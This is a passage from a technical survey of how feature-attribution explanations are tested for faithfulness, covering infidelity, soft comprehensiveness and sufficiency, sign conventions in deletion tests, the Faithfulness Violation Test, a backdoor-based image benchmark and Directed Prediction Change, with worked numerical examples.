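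*Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) reports an odd result that a mix-up of this kind might explain. It measured infidelity under Gaussian noise on 100 documents, using some models simple enough to provide their own true explanations. The true explanation's infidelity was between LIME's and SHAP's for logistic regression, and slightly worse than both for another interpretable model. Yet the coefficients of a linear score predict every change in that score exactly, so their infidelity should be zero under any perturbation. Another possible cause is that the explanation described the log-odds while the test measured probabilities.

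#### Does low infidelity make an explanation more useful?

Yeh and colleagues tested this with images that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption, then asked 16 people to work out from an explanation which half the model used. Accuracy was 47% with the gradient (infidelity 0.55), 50% with a smoothed gradient (0.38) and 53% with integrated gradients (0.35). It was 88% with the attribution that minimised infidelity. This is weaker support than it seems, because the perturbations removed exactly the left or right half of the image, so that attribution was built around the two answers people had to choose between.

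Low infidelity does not guarantee good results on other tests. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features in which removing each one alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions, with k = 2 for comprehensiveness and sufficiency:

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
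| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The one with a perfect result on infidelity does worst on the other two because the features interact. The two features with the largest individual effects are not the pair whose joint removal lowers the model's score most.

### Masking words in proportion to their scores

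Comprehensiveness and sufficiency either remove a word completely or keep it. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed a gradual version. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their tests set some of these numbers to zero at random instead of deleting the token. If a token has a score of 0.8, *soft comprehensiveness* sets each number to zero with probability 0.8, and *soft sufficiency* keeps each number with probability 0.8. The scores must therefore lie between 0 and 1. The method applies to every token, so the researcher does not have to choose a cut-off. Zhao and Aletras also expected text with partly masked tokens to resemble the model's training data more closely than text with missing tokens.

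With p for the probability of the predicted class and a blank input in which every embedding is zero, the measures are:

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(masked)) / (p(full) − p(blank))

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(masked)) / (p(full) − p(blank))

High is good for both, unlike in the original definition of sufficiency.

#### Diagnosticity

Zhao and Aletras checked whether the soft versions were better tests by measuring their *diagnosticity*, a measure that Chun Sik Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It uses pairs of explanations for the same input, one from a real attribution method and one made of random scores. Diagnosticity is the fraction of pairs in which the test rates the real one as more faithful. It assumes that real methods are usually more faithful than random numbers.

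Across four text datasets and five attribution methods, the average diagnosticity was:

| Test | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did significantly better, but all four values are low. Soft comprehensiveness is only slightly above the 0.5 that a coin toss would give, and the other three are below it. Ties may explain part of this, because the formulas treat any rise in probability as a fall of zero, and a tie does not count as a win for the real attribution.

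Switching to the soft version can also change which attribution method looks best. DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of a network's neurons on the input with their activity on a reference input, had the highest diagnosticity of the five methods under soft comprehensiveness (0.561) but the second lowest under ordinary comprehensiveness (0.372).

#### The 2026 correction

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identified a flaw of soft masking in a later version of the two measures, made for models that generate text. The average score determines how much of the text the test masks. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and another gives them (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The proportions are identical, but soft sufficiency keeps 40% of the text for the first method and 20% for the second. The second method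 will probably look worse simply because the model receives less of the text.

Soft comprehensiveness has the same bias, since higher scores remove more of the text. An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 contains no information about which tokens matter. Under Zhao and Aletras's formulas, it would still get perfect results on both tests, because soft sufficiency would mask nothing and soft comprehensiveness would mask everything. The bias could also have affected the diagnosticity results if the random scores had a different average from the real ones.

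The correction makes every attribution keep the same expected share of the text, π. It raises all the scores in an attribution to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

The researcher then runs the soft tests with the transformed scores, repeats this for values of π between 0 and 1, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. High soft sufficiency at a small π means the attribution identifies a few tokens that are nearly enough to produce the prediction.

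This removes the difference in quantity, but two attributions that differ only by a constant factor can still get different results. With π = 0.4, the scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) do not change, while scores half as large, (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), become about (0.61, 0.42, 0.29, 0.29). The order is the same in both sets, but the gaps between scores are smaller in the second.

The paper applied the corrected tests to Llama and Mistral, two families of language models. Its new attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

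### Soundness and completeness

An attribution can give credit to features that the model does not use, or fail to give credit to features that it does use. Li and colleagues defined a measure for each error:

- *Soundness* is the share of the total attribution that belongs to features the model uses.
- *Completeness* is the share of the model's predictive information that lies in features with a score above zero.

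Both definitions assume that no score is negative, which is true of the shifted attribution in the five-feature example. This attribution gives 5 of its 27 points to C, which has no effect, so its soundness is 22/27, or 0.81. Its completeness is 1 because every feature has a positive score.

Nobody knows in advance which features a real model uses, so Li and his co-authors estimate both measures from the model's accuracy on a dataset. To estimate soundness, they remove almost all the features and restore them in batches, highest scores first. If a batch raises the accuracy by less than a small threshold, they count its features as unused. They stop at a chosen accuracy and calculate the share of the restored features' total attribution that belongs to the useful batches. This is an approximation, because some features may help only in combination with others that are still missing.

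The completeness test removes every feature whose score is above a chosen value and measures the fall in accuracy. A larger fall means a more complete attribution. A deletion test instead removes a fixed share of the features, such as the top 20%, whatever their scores are.

They checked the measures on a linear model with 200 features whose correct attribution they knew. Deleting some of the correct scores left soundness at 1, as it should, because the remaining scores still belonged to features that the model used. They also made two altered versions of an image classifier's heat-maps, one with attribution removed and one with attribution added, while hardly changing the order of the pixels. The two versions looked clearly different, but their deletion curves overlapped.

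However, neither measure checks whether each score has the right size. The overstated attribution differs from the correct one only in B, which the model does use, so the error does not reduce soundness. The error can even make the attribution look more complete if we use the model score in place of accuracy. With a cut-off of 3, we remove only A under the correct scores, and the model score falls by 4. Under the overstated scores, we remove both A and B, and it falls by 6. Infidelity with single-feature removals does penalise the error.

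### How many model runs does each test need?

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compares how much computation several tests need by counting runs of the model. Deletion needs one run for each step, while Sensitivity-n and infidelity need one for each random sample. But Sensitivity-n and infidelity evaluate the whole attribution, whereas a deletion test that stops early evaluates only the highest scores.

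| Test | Model runs, besides the one on the original input |
|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion | One per step |
| Faithfulness correlation | One per sampled subset |
| Sensitivity-n | One per sampled subset for each n; Ancona and colleagues used 100 subsets |
| Infidelity | One per sampled perturbation; *FRInGe* uses 50 |
| Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency | One per random mask for each test, plus one on the blank input |
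| Corrected soft tests | The same, for each value of π |
| Soundness | One per batch of restored features, for every input in the dataset |
| Completeness | One per cut-off, for every input in the dataset |

Sampling is necessary because the number of subsets grows quickly. Five features have 10 subsets of size two, while 100 features have about 17 trillion subsets of size ten. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the correlation may be inaccurate for this reason.

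Infidelity estimates can be especially noisy when an attribution has a few large errors, because the result depends on how often the sample includes them. The overstated attribution has a squared error of 3.61 when the test removes B and 0 otherwise. With 50 random removals, the estimate of its infidelity has a standard error of 0.20, more than a quarter of the true value of 0.72. With ten removals, there is an 11% chance that none of them removes B and the attribution appears perfect. Halving the standard error takes four times as many removals. Averaging over many inputs also reduces the noise when researchers compare attribution methods, but it doesn't help when someone needs to check a single explanation, such as the reasons for one rejected loan.

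## When do the tests ignore whether a score is positive or negative?

Deletion and insertion tests use an attribution only to rank the features, and a ranking doesn't show which scores are positive or negative. Applying any increasing function to the scores keeps their order, so both curves stay the same. For example, the shifted attribution, which adds 5 to every correct score, has the same deletion area as the correct one, −1.4. Subtracting 5 from every correct score also leaves the area at −1.4, even though the new scores, (−1, −3, −5, −6, −8), make all five features, including A, look like evidence against the output.

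A shift like this can happen by accident. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) rescale heat-maps to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them with object outlines. A common way to rescale is to subtract the lowest score and divide by the range, which would turn the correct attribution into (1, 0.71, 0.43, 0.29, 0). C, which has no effect, would score 0.43, and E, the strongest evidence against the output, would score 0. Anyone who read these numbers as contributions would be wrong about three of the five features, but the deletion area would not change.

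The deletion run contains enough evidence to catch the error. In the example, the model score rises from −3 to −2 when the test removes D, then to 1 when it removes E. Comparing these steps with the shifted scores would show that two features with positive scores had been holding the output down. The area is only a sum of all the steps and doesn't include that comparison.

### Adding a constant does not change a correlation

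Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the scores, but it can also miss wrong signs. The shifted attribution keeps its correlation of 1 because adding a constant c to every score changes the sum for every set of n features by the same amount, nc. An attribution can therefore have a perfect correlation with every score positive, or with every score negative. Reversing all the signs does change the result, turning a correlation of 1 into −1.

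The shift leaves the correlation unchanged only because the sets are all the same size. If the test includes each feature with a probability of one half, the sets range from no features to all five, and the shift adds between 0 and 25 to the predictions. The correlation is still 1 for the correct attribution but falls to 0.55 for the shifted one. But common software uses sets of equal size. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, draws 100 random sets of 224 features by default, and beexai, another toolkit, also removes a fixed number of features. The correlation version of Sensitivity-n uses several sizes, but it calculates a separate correlation for each, so the shift still has no effect.

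Checking the total would expose the shifted attribution, whose scores add up to 27 instead of 2. But the right total doesn't guarantee the right signs either. Dividing the correct scores by ten and adding 0.36 gives a *compressed* attribution:

(0.76, 0.56, 0.36, 0.26, 0.06)

These scores add up to 2. They have the best possible deletion and insertion areas and a correlation of 1, even though they show all five features as supporting the output. Infidelity does penalise them, with a value of 4.7 if each perturbation removes one feature.

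### Ranking by absolute value

Many tests discard the signs before they start, by ranking features in magnitude order. For the correct attribution, this order is A, E, B, D, C. Removing the features one by one gives the scores 3, −1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, and the deletion area is

(1.5 − 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8

The same correct explanation therefore scores −1.4 or 0.8, depending on the convention, and its insertion area falls from 5.4 to 3.2. The 0.8 and 3.2 are worse results because E comes second, and removing E raises the model score by 3.

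We can see which errors each convention reveals by adding two attributions with wrong signs, one with only the sign of E reversed and the other with every sign reversed.

| Attribution | Scores for A to E | Deletion area, signed order | Deletion area, magnitude order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (4, 2, 0, −1, −3) | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Shifted | (9, 7, 5, 4, 2) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| E reversed | (4, 2, 0, −1, 3) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
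| All reversed | (−4, −2, 0, 1, 3) | 5.4 | 0.8 |

Reversing E's sign makes the result worse with the signed order, and reversing every sign gives the worst result possible, but neither change affects the result with the magnitude order. The correct attribution has four non-zero scores, so their signs can be assigned in 16 ways, all with an area of 0.8. The shifted attribution does better than the correct one, because its scores are all positive and its order stays A, B, C, D, E.

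#### Recording absolute changes

Some tests also ignore whether the output rises or falls. They record a change of 3 if removing E raises the score by 3, just as they would if E supported the output and removing it lowered the score by 3.

This causes a further problem when a test removes several features together, because opposite effects cancel. A and E have the two largest correct scores by magnitude. Removing both changes the model score from 3 to 2, so comprehensiveness is only 1. An attribution that wrongly ranked C second would do better, because removing A and C changes the score by 4.

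Absolute changes can also reverse the meaning of sufficiency. Keeping only A and B gives a sufficiency of −4 with the original definition, which is very good, but 4 with absolute changes, which is poor. Keeping only B and C leaves the score at exactly 3, so this pair has a perfect absolute sufficiency of 0, although C does nothing and the pair omits A, the most important feature. A low absolute value means that the selected features reproduce the output, but they may not support it.

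#### Both conventions are in use

Papers differ on both choices. Subhash and colleagues define a ranking as running from the largest to the smallest weight, which is the signed order, but their formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency use absolute changes. Sarpong and Commey say that both comprehensiveness and the insertion test rank features by attribution magnitude. Signed and absolute rankings are the same for methods such as raw attention, whose scores are never negative, so a paper that tests only such methods doesn't need to specify which it uses.

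*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that measures how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. Its tests rank words by absolute attribution, remove or keep a fraction of them, and record the absolute change in the output. A word that strongly reduces a text's agency score would therefore count just as much as one that strongly increases it. The paper uses the test results to compare explanation methods and to choose a baseline for integrated gradients.

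Measuring the absolute change in a model's output is a natural choice when no output is the "right" one. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masks past entries in a sales history, from most to least important, and tracks how far the forecast moves. The curve in this deletion test shows distance from the original forecast, so a steeper rise is better. Over 30 series, the attribution order moved the forecast significantly faster than a random order did. This is evidence that the explanations identified influential entries, but not that they correctly identified which entries raised the forecast and which lowered it.

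Whether a test ignores sign may depend on a single software setting. In the Quantus toolkit, pixel-flipping, a deletion test for images, has an option to take absolute values. It is off by default, but the usage example in the documentation turns it on. Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation have the same option. Turning it on would reduce the correct attribution's faithfulness correlation from 1 to 0.35 but leave the shifted attribution's at 1. Two papers could therefore report scores for the same Quantus metric that measure different things.

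Another approach uses the sign as a cut-off. Subhash and colleagues describe two measures, from a 2020 paper by Wang and co-authors, that use only the features with positive scores. *Necessity ordering* removes these features one by one and averages how far the output stays above the baseline output, counting anything below as zero, so a lower result is better. *Sufficiency ordering* restores them one by one and averages how far the output rises above the baseline output, capping each step at the output of the final step. Here a higher result is better.

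Using the sign in this way still does not reliably favour the correct attribution. In the example, the correct attribution has two positive scores and the shifted one has five. The correct attribution does better under sufficiency ordering, where higher is better (3.33 against 1.67). The shifted one does better under necessity ordering, where lower is better (0.33 against 0.67), because its three extra positive scores add three zeros to the average.

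### A test for the sign of the top feature

Liu and colleagues proposed the *Faithfulness Violation Test* to check the sign directly. It finds the feature with the largest absolute score, removes it, and compares the direction of the change with the sign of the score. If i* is that feature and φ is its score, the calculation is:

ΔC = probability of the predicted class for the full input − probability with i* removed

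violation = 1 if φ × ΔC < 0, and 0 otherwise

The probability should fall if the score is positive, making ΔC positive, and rise if the score is negative. The violation rate is the share of explanations, over many inputs, whose most prominent score has the wrong sign.

They applied the test to nine explanation methods, using nine datasets and eight model architectures, two of them transformers. The datasets covered six tasks: sentiment analysis, topic classification, detecting paraphrases, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a text, and answering questions about an image. To avoid depending on one way of removing a word or image region, they averaged the results of three: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token or a vector of zeros.

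The table gives their average violation rates and, for transformers, the average comprehensiveness. Four of the methods apply only to transformers.

| Method | Violations, other attention models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × size of the input vectors | 24.4% | 42.3% | 0.146 |
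| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Partial layer-wise relevance propagation | n/a | 46.1% | 0.148 |
| Attention rollout | n/a | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Transformer attention attribution | n/a | 26.5% | 0.194 |
| Generic attention attribution | n/a | 21.2% | 0.318 |

On transformers, raw attention has almost five times the comprehensiveness of random scores but is barely better at indicating whether a region raises or lowers the model's confidence. It can find regions that matter, but nearly half of the regions it ranks highest lower the model's confidence. Attention × gradient gets the direction wrong far less often than raw attention but has slightly lower comprehensiveness, so a researcher who used only comprehensiveness would choose raw attention.

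The rates also depend heavily on the model. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on one image-question model and 23% on a convolutional text model. For almost all methods, adding layers to a network increased the number of violations.

#### Comparison with four existing metrics

Liu and colleagues also checked whether existing metrics would have revealed these errors. They tested sufficiency, comprehensiveness, the area under the curve of the model's accuracy as top-ranked features are replaced, and the rank correlation between absolute scores and absolute changes in the output. For each metric, they compared the scores of equal numbers of explanations from each violation level. The score distributions were very similar, even between explanations with no violations and those with the highest violation level.

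They suggest this is because lower-ranked features often have the correct sign. The existing metrics average over many features, which can hide a mistake about the top one. They illustrate this comparison with only three explanation methods on one transformer and one dataset. The averages in the table suggest that the metrics are somewhat related to violations, since generic attention attribution has both the fewest violations and the highest comprehensiveness.

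#### Why attention weights do badly

An attention weight is always positive, so raw attention produces a violation whenever its top-ranked feature reduces the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model classifies as negative. The two phrases push the prediction in opposite directions, but both get positive attention weights.

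To test this explanation, they combined attention weights with different parts of the gradient:

| Scores | Yelp reviews | AG-News articles | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Adding only the sign reduces violations substantially, which supports their explanation. But adding only the absolute gradient reduces them more on all three datasets, slightly on two and by a wide margin on AG-News, even though those scores are still never negative. A method without signs can avoid violations by choosing a top feature that supports the output. The problem with raw attention is therefore partly missing signs and partly poor choice of the top feature. Having signs is not enough either, since input × gradient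 has them and its violation rate on transformers is still higher than that of random scores.

#### What the test leaves unchecked

The violation test checks one sign per explanation, that of the score with the largest absolute value. In the five-feature example, A has the largest shifted score. That score is positive and removing A lowers the output, so the shifted attribution passes despite being wrong about D and E. The compressed attribution passes for the same reason. The version with 5 subtracted from every score, in which all features count against the output, also passes, because its largest absolute score is E's −8 and removing E raises the output.

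The size of the change doesn't matter either. A fall of 0.001 in the probability counts the same as a fall of 0.5, so a violation can be serious or trivial. Measures such as truthfulness and Ranked Faithful Truthfulness extend the check to the sign of every feature's score.

### Do attributions score better without their signs?

Attributions often do better on tests after losing their signs, though one might expect them to do worse if the signs carried useful information. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They gave each model a *backdoor* by training it to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a particular trigger pattern. Because they add the trigger themselves, they know which pixels caused the prediction.

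Their benchmark, BackX, replaces the pixels that an attribution ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean image. If the attribution has found the trigger, the backdoor should stop working. To compare absolute with original scores, they replaced as many pixels as the trigger occupied, then measured how often the backdoor still worked and how much of the trigger the attribution had found.

All three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on all three image datasets. For methods that integrate gradients from a reference image, the benefit varied and was smaller on datasets with darker images, which are closer to the reference. Taking absolute values made almost no difference to Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat-map from a network's internal layers. Yang and colleagues used absolute scores for the gradient-based methods and original scores for the others in the rest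 of their comparisons.

They suggest that a gradient mainly captures how strongly a pixel influences the output, regardless of the direction in which the pixel changes. The gradient's sign can mislead. Suppose the model's score is 5 − 2x, where x is the brightness of a pixel. The pixel is black (x = 0), and the test replaces it with white (x = 1). The gradient is −2, but the replacement lowers the score from 5 to 3, so the black pixel was adding 2 to the score compared with a white one. Taking the absolute value of the gradient moves this pixel to its proper place near the top of the ranking.

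The BackX result is therefore a good reason not to read a gradient's sign as the sign of a contribution. It is much weaker evidence on whether the signs of contributions matter. The benchmark identifies pixels that cause a prediction, but it has no known set of pixels that count against the prediction, so an attribution doesn't score better for correctly giving such pixels negative values.

#### Removing the sign at each step of integrated gradients

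Myana and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. Their method, *entropy-regularized integrated gradients* (ERIG), changes a black image into the actual one in small steps. At each step, it divides the change in the model's output among the pixels, giving larger shares to those with larger squared gradients. Squaring removes the gradient's sign, so every share is positive. A pixel's final score can still be negative if its shares of the decreases in output add up to more than its shares of the increases.

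They compared this with a variant that multiplies each share by the sign of the pixel's gradient. Otherwise the two versions are identical. Across six image models, the results were:

| Test | ERIG | Signed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.33–0.56 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.41–0.73 | 0.31–0.44 |
| Overlap with the object, as a share of their combined area (high is good) | 0.11–0.16 | 0.18–0.25 |
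| Share of pixels correctly classed as object or background (high is good) | 0.60–0.71 | 0.49–0.53 |

ERIG did better on deletion and insertion for every model. The signed variant did better on overlap for every model, and also did better by 27–85% on the F1 score, another measure of agreement with the object's outline. But ERIG did better on another localisation measure, classifying more pixels correctly.

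Myana and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation. Background pixels often push the output up at some steps and down at others, so their signed contributions cancel and the heat-map concentrates on the object. The model may still respond to those pixels in the actual image, and deletion and insertion tests measure that response. Myana and colleagues say that ERIG maps sensitivity and the signed variant maps coherence. Matching an object's outline is not itself evidence of faithfulness, because the model may rely on the background.

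The five-feature example gives the opposite result because its gradients never change sign. The output rises steadily from 1 to 3 along the path, so every ERIG score is positive. With the setting the researchers recommend, the scores are about (1.775, 0.033, 0.009, 0.012, 0.172), which puts the features in magnitude order and gives a deletion area of 0.8. The signed variant makes D and E negative and C zero, which restores the signed order and gives the best possible area, −1.4. The unsigned version's advantage on images therefore comes from gradients that fluctuate along the path, and is not evidence that deletion tests favour unsigned scores in general.

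### When ignoring the sign is acceptable

A deletion test that removes features in signed order can detect some sign errors. If the test continues until no features are left, it checks the position of every feature relative to the others. In an additive model, an order gets the best result only if the features that count against the output are removed last. A wrong sign affects the result whenever it moves a feature past another with a different effect, as the reversed score for E did. The test misses only errors that preserve the order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* accordingly describes its aim as ranking relative feature importance, a claim these areas can support.

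This defence is weaker for tests that stop early. If the test in the example stops after two removals, an attribution could present E as neutral and D as the strongest evidence against the output without changing the result.

Some users need only the size of a score, not its sign. If a hospital's logo on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, for example, the developer has found a problem whether the logo raises or lowers the model's output. The developer can rank features by absolute value and record absolute changes in the output, but should also remove features one at a time so that opposite effects don't cancel.

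A rejected loan applicant needs to know whether each factor counted for or against them. If the steady job in the earlier loan example had contributed −0.7 instead of −0.4, a ranking by magnitude would place it above the card balance, which contributed 0.6. Software that reported the top two factors would then give ten years in the same job as a reason for the rejection.

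## Why can a correct sign look wrong to a deletion test?

Suppose a rejected loan applicant earns less than average, and the model predicts a lower risk of default for higher incomes. One explanation gives income a negative score because raising it would lower the predicted risk. Another gives it a positive score because this applicant's low income raised the predicted risk. Both signs are correct, because the first score describes the effect of increasing income and the second describes the effect of the applicant's current income compared with a baseline.

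A gradient has the first meaning, which we will call a *slope*. SHAP and integrated gradients have the second, a *contribution*. In a linear model,

contribution = slope × (present value − baseline)

so the two signs agree if the value is above its baseline and disagree if it is below.

Slopes and contributions can rank features differently even when their signs agree. Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The next dollar should go into the second investment, because its slope is larger. But for someone with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second contributes $10,000.

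A deletion test checks every list of scores as if the scores were contributions. For the model s = 2u + v at u = −3 and v = 4, with a baseline of 0, the slopes are (2, 1) and the contributions are (−6, 4).

| Ranking | Full input | First removal | Second removal | Deletion area (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By slope: u, v | −2 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| By contribution: v, u | −2 | −6 | 0 | −3.5 |

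The gradient describes this model exactly, yet it gets the worst possible result on the deletion test. Removing u raises it from −3 to 0. This increases the model score, as the positive slope predicts, but a good result on the test requires the score to fall.

### What a gradient guarantees

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, called an attribution *locally qualitatively faithful* if a positive score means that a small enough increase in the feature raises the output and a small enough decrease lowers it, with the reverse for a negative score. They proved that the gradient has this property for every differentiable classifier. No other method with this property can give a feature the opposite sign to the gradient.

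The guarantee may cover only a small region. In the paper's example, a classifier's output is the logistic function of x², which is 0.56 at x = −0.5, 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 1. Increasing x from −0.5 first lowers the output and then raises it, so no single sign is right for the whole range. If the output only rises or only falls as each feature increases, the gradient's signs hold everywhere.

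Their second property, *local quantitative faithfulness*, concerns size. For a classifier C, an input x, a change h and an attribution φ, it requires

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·φ + e(h)

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h as h approaches zero. Only the gradient satisfies this. The condition is almost the definition of a derivative, so the result will persuade only those who already accept that scores should describe small changes.

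Potyka and his co-authors also tested several methods on logistic regression, using the model's weights as the correct answer. Across three datasets, the average rank correlation with the weights was 1 for the gradient and at least 0.98 for LIME, but only 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. They concluded that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's behaviour at all. But correct contributions would also correlate poorly with the weights. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, body mass index had a large positive weight and a slightly negative SHAP score, as we would expect if the patient's index was below average.

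The distinction matters when people use contributions to decide what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a positive score from SHAP or integrated gradients does not, in general, mean that increasing the feature will increase the output. Two models can respond in opposite ways near the input and still receive the same score, because the score also depends on how the model behaves near the baseline. For flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only these scores is not guaranteed to predict the direction of the change better than by random guessing.

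They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to random.

### Why gradients score near random

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, studied the opposite mismatch, applying a test designed for contributions to slopes. They first proved that an attribution gets the best possible deletion result if it satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n along the whole path to the baseline and its ranking stays the same as features are removed. Under Sensitivity-1, each score equals the fall in the model's output that removing the feature would cause, so removing the feature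 with the highest score causes the largest fall. The same argument applies to the remaining features after each removal. An attribution can meet these conditions only if the model is additive between the input and the baseline, so the theorem does not cover models with interactions.

Their experiments used credit records with 20 features and photographs of skin lesions, with a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. They compared seven methods: the gradient, three variants of it, LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLiftSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP. On the ordinary deletion test, the methods that measure contributions did best on all four models. The gradient did only slightly better than random scores, even on the linear models.

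Arithmetic can explain the linear result. A linear model has the same slopes for every input, so for a given class the gradient always ranks the features in the same order for deletion. The baseline was each feature's average value, so each feature's contribution to the linear score averages zero across the dataset, and no fixed order can do better on average than a random one. The gradient's poor result doesn't show whether its slopes are correct.

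They also removed the final multiplication from integrated gradients, which turns its scores from contributions into something closer to slopes. The usual version consistently scored better on the ordinary test.

### Directed Prediction Change

To evaluate slopes, Iselborn and his co-authors proposed *Directed Prediction Change* (DPC), which corrects each step of the deletion test for direction:

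directed fall = sign of the feature's score × sign of (present value − baseline) × (model score before removal − model score after)

We count a fall in the model's score as positive throughout. The paper's equation counts it as negative, but some of its worked examples count it as positive. In a linear model, a correct slope then gives a positive directed fall under our convention, whether removal raises or lowers the feature's value.

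| Scores tested | Feature removed | Sign of score | Sign of value − baseline | Fall | Directed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes (2, 1) | u | + | − | −6 | 6 |
| | v | + | + | 4 | 4 |
| Contributions (−6, 4) | v | + | + | 4 | 4 |
| | u | − | − | −6 | −6 |

The gradient now passes, and the correct contribution of u counts as an error. DPC therefore tests only slopes, and the researchers recommend using it alongside the ordinary test. Both tests can use the same model runs.

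The final result is the gap between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves, with more weight on early steps. A large gap is good.

This subtraction can reward wrong signs. In the five-feature example, slopes and contributions are equal, so the correct attribution is right in both senses. In magnitude order, its directed falls are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The shifted attribution, with its wrong signs for D and E, gives 4, 2, 0, −1 and −3. Adding these up step by step produces the curves:

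| Curve | Correct | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 4, 7, 9, 10, 10 | 4, 6, 6, 5, 2 |
| Least relevant first | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | −3, −4, −4, −2, 2 |
| Gap | 4, 6, 6, 4, 0 | 7, 10, 10, 7, 0 |

The correct attribution does better on the first curve, but the shifted one has the larger gap. D and E come last in the shifted ranking, so their wrong signs lower the curve that the test subtracts. The paper doesn't specify whether DPC ranks features by signed or absolute score. Signed order would make the correct attribution's gap even smaller, at 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0.

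#### Results

DPC reversed the earlier results. On the linear models, the gradient scored substantially better than the other methods, and on the credit data DeepLiftSHAP often did worse than random scores. Integrated gradients now did better without the multiplication, although the difference was smaller on images.

The researchers evaluated 4,744 configurations, each a method with particular settings on one model. About 4,530 of these were versions of LIME, so the total provides little evidence about the other six methods. The researchers compared DPC with infidelity under small Gaussian perturbations, which also tests slopes. Good explanations have low infidelity and high DPC, so the rank correlation should be negative if the two tests agree.

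| Data and model | All methods except LIME | LIME only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit, neural network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin images, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

For LIME on the credit network, the two tests ranked the settings in nearly opposite orders. Iselborn and his co-authors suspect that outliers and a very narrow range of infidelity values caused this, and they interpret the disagreement as a weakness of infidelity. It could equally be a weakness of DPC, since neither test provides a known correct answer.

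They also cite the small number of LIME settings that no other setting beat on both tests: 9 and 21 out of 729 for the credit models, and 11 and 13 out of 1,536 for the image models. These counts aren't evidence that the tests agree, because two unrelated rankings would leave about 7 such settings out of 729 and about 8 out of 1,536, on average.

Some of the outliers were LIME explanations with almost every score close to zero. Infidelity ranked these last, while DPC scored them near zero, above some explanations with larger but misleading scores. The researchers prefer DPC's ranking because a user can easily see that an explanation is empty, whereas a wrong one may look convincing. That argument is about how people use explanations, and the empty ones still had the largest errors in predicting how the model responds to small changes.

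DPC's clearest advantage is speed. It needed 40 runs of the model per image, 20 for each removal order, while infidelity needed 640. Evaluating the skin-lesion network took about 10 minutes on average with DPC and 82 with infidelity. The speed-up was 8.3 times by the mean and 9.9 times by the median. DPC also gives the same result every time because it uses no random sampling. The speed-up depends on the number of samples used for infidelity, which the researchers set high because smaller samples could not reliably separate the methods.

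### Patches and large changes

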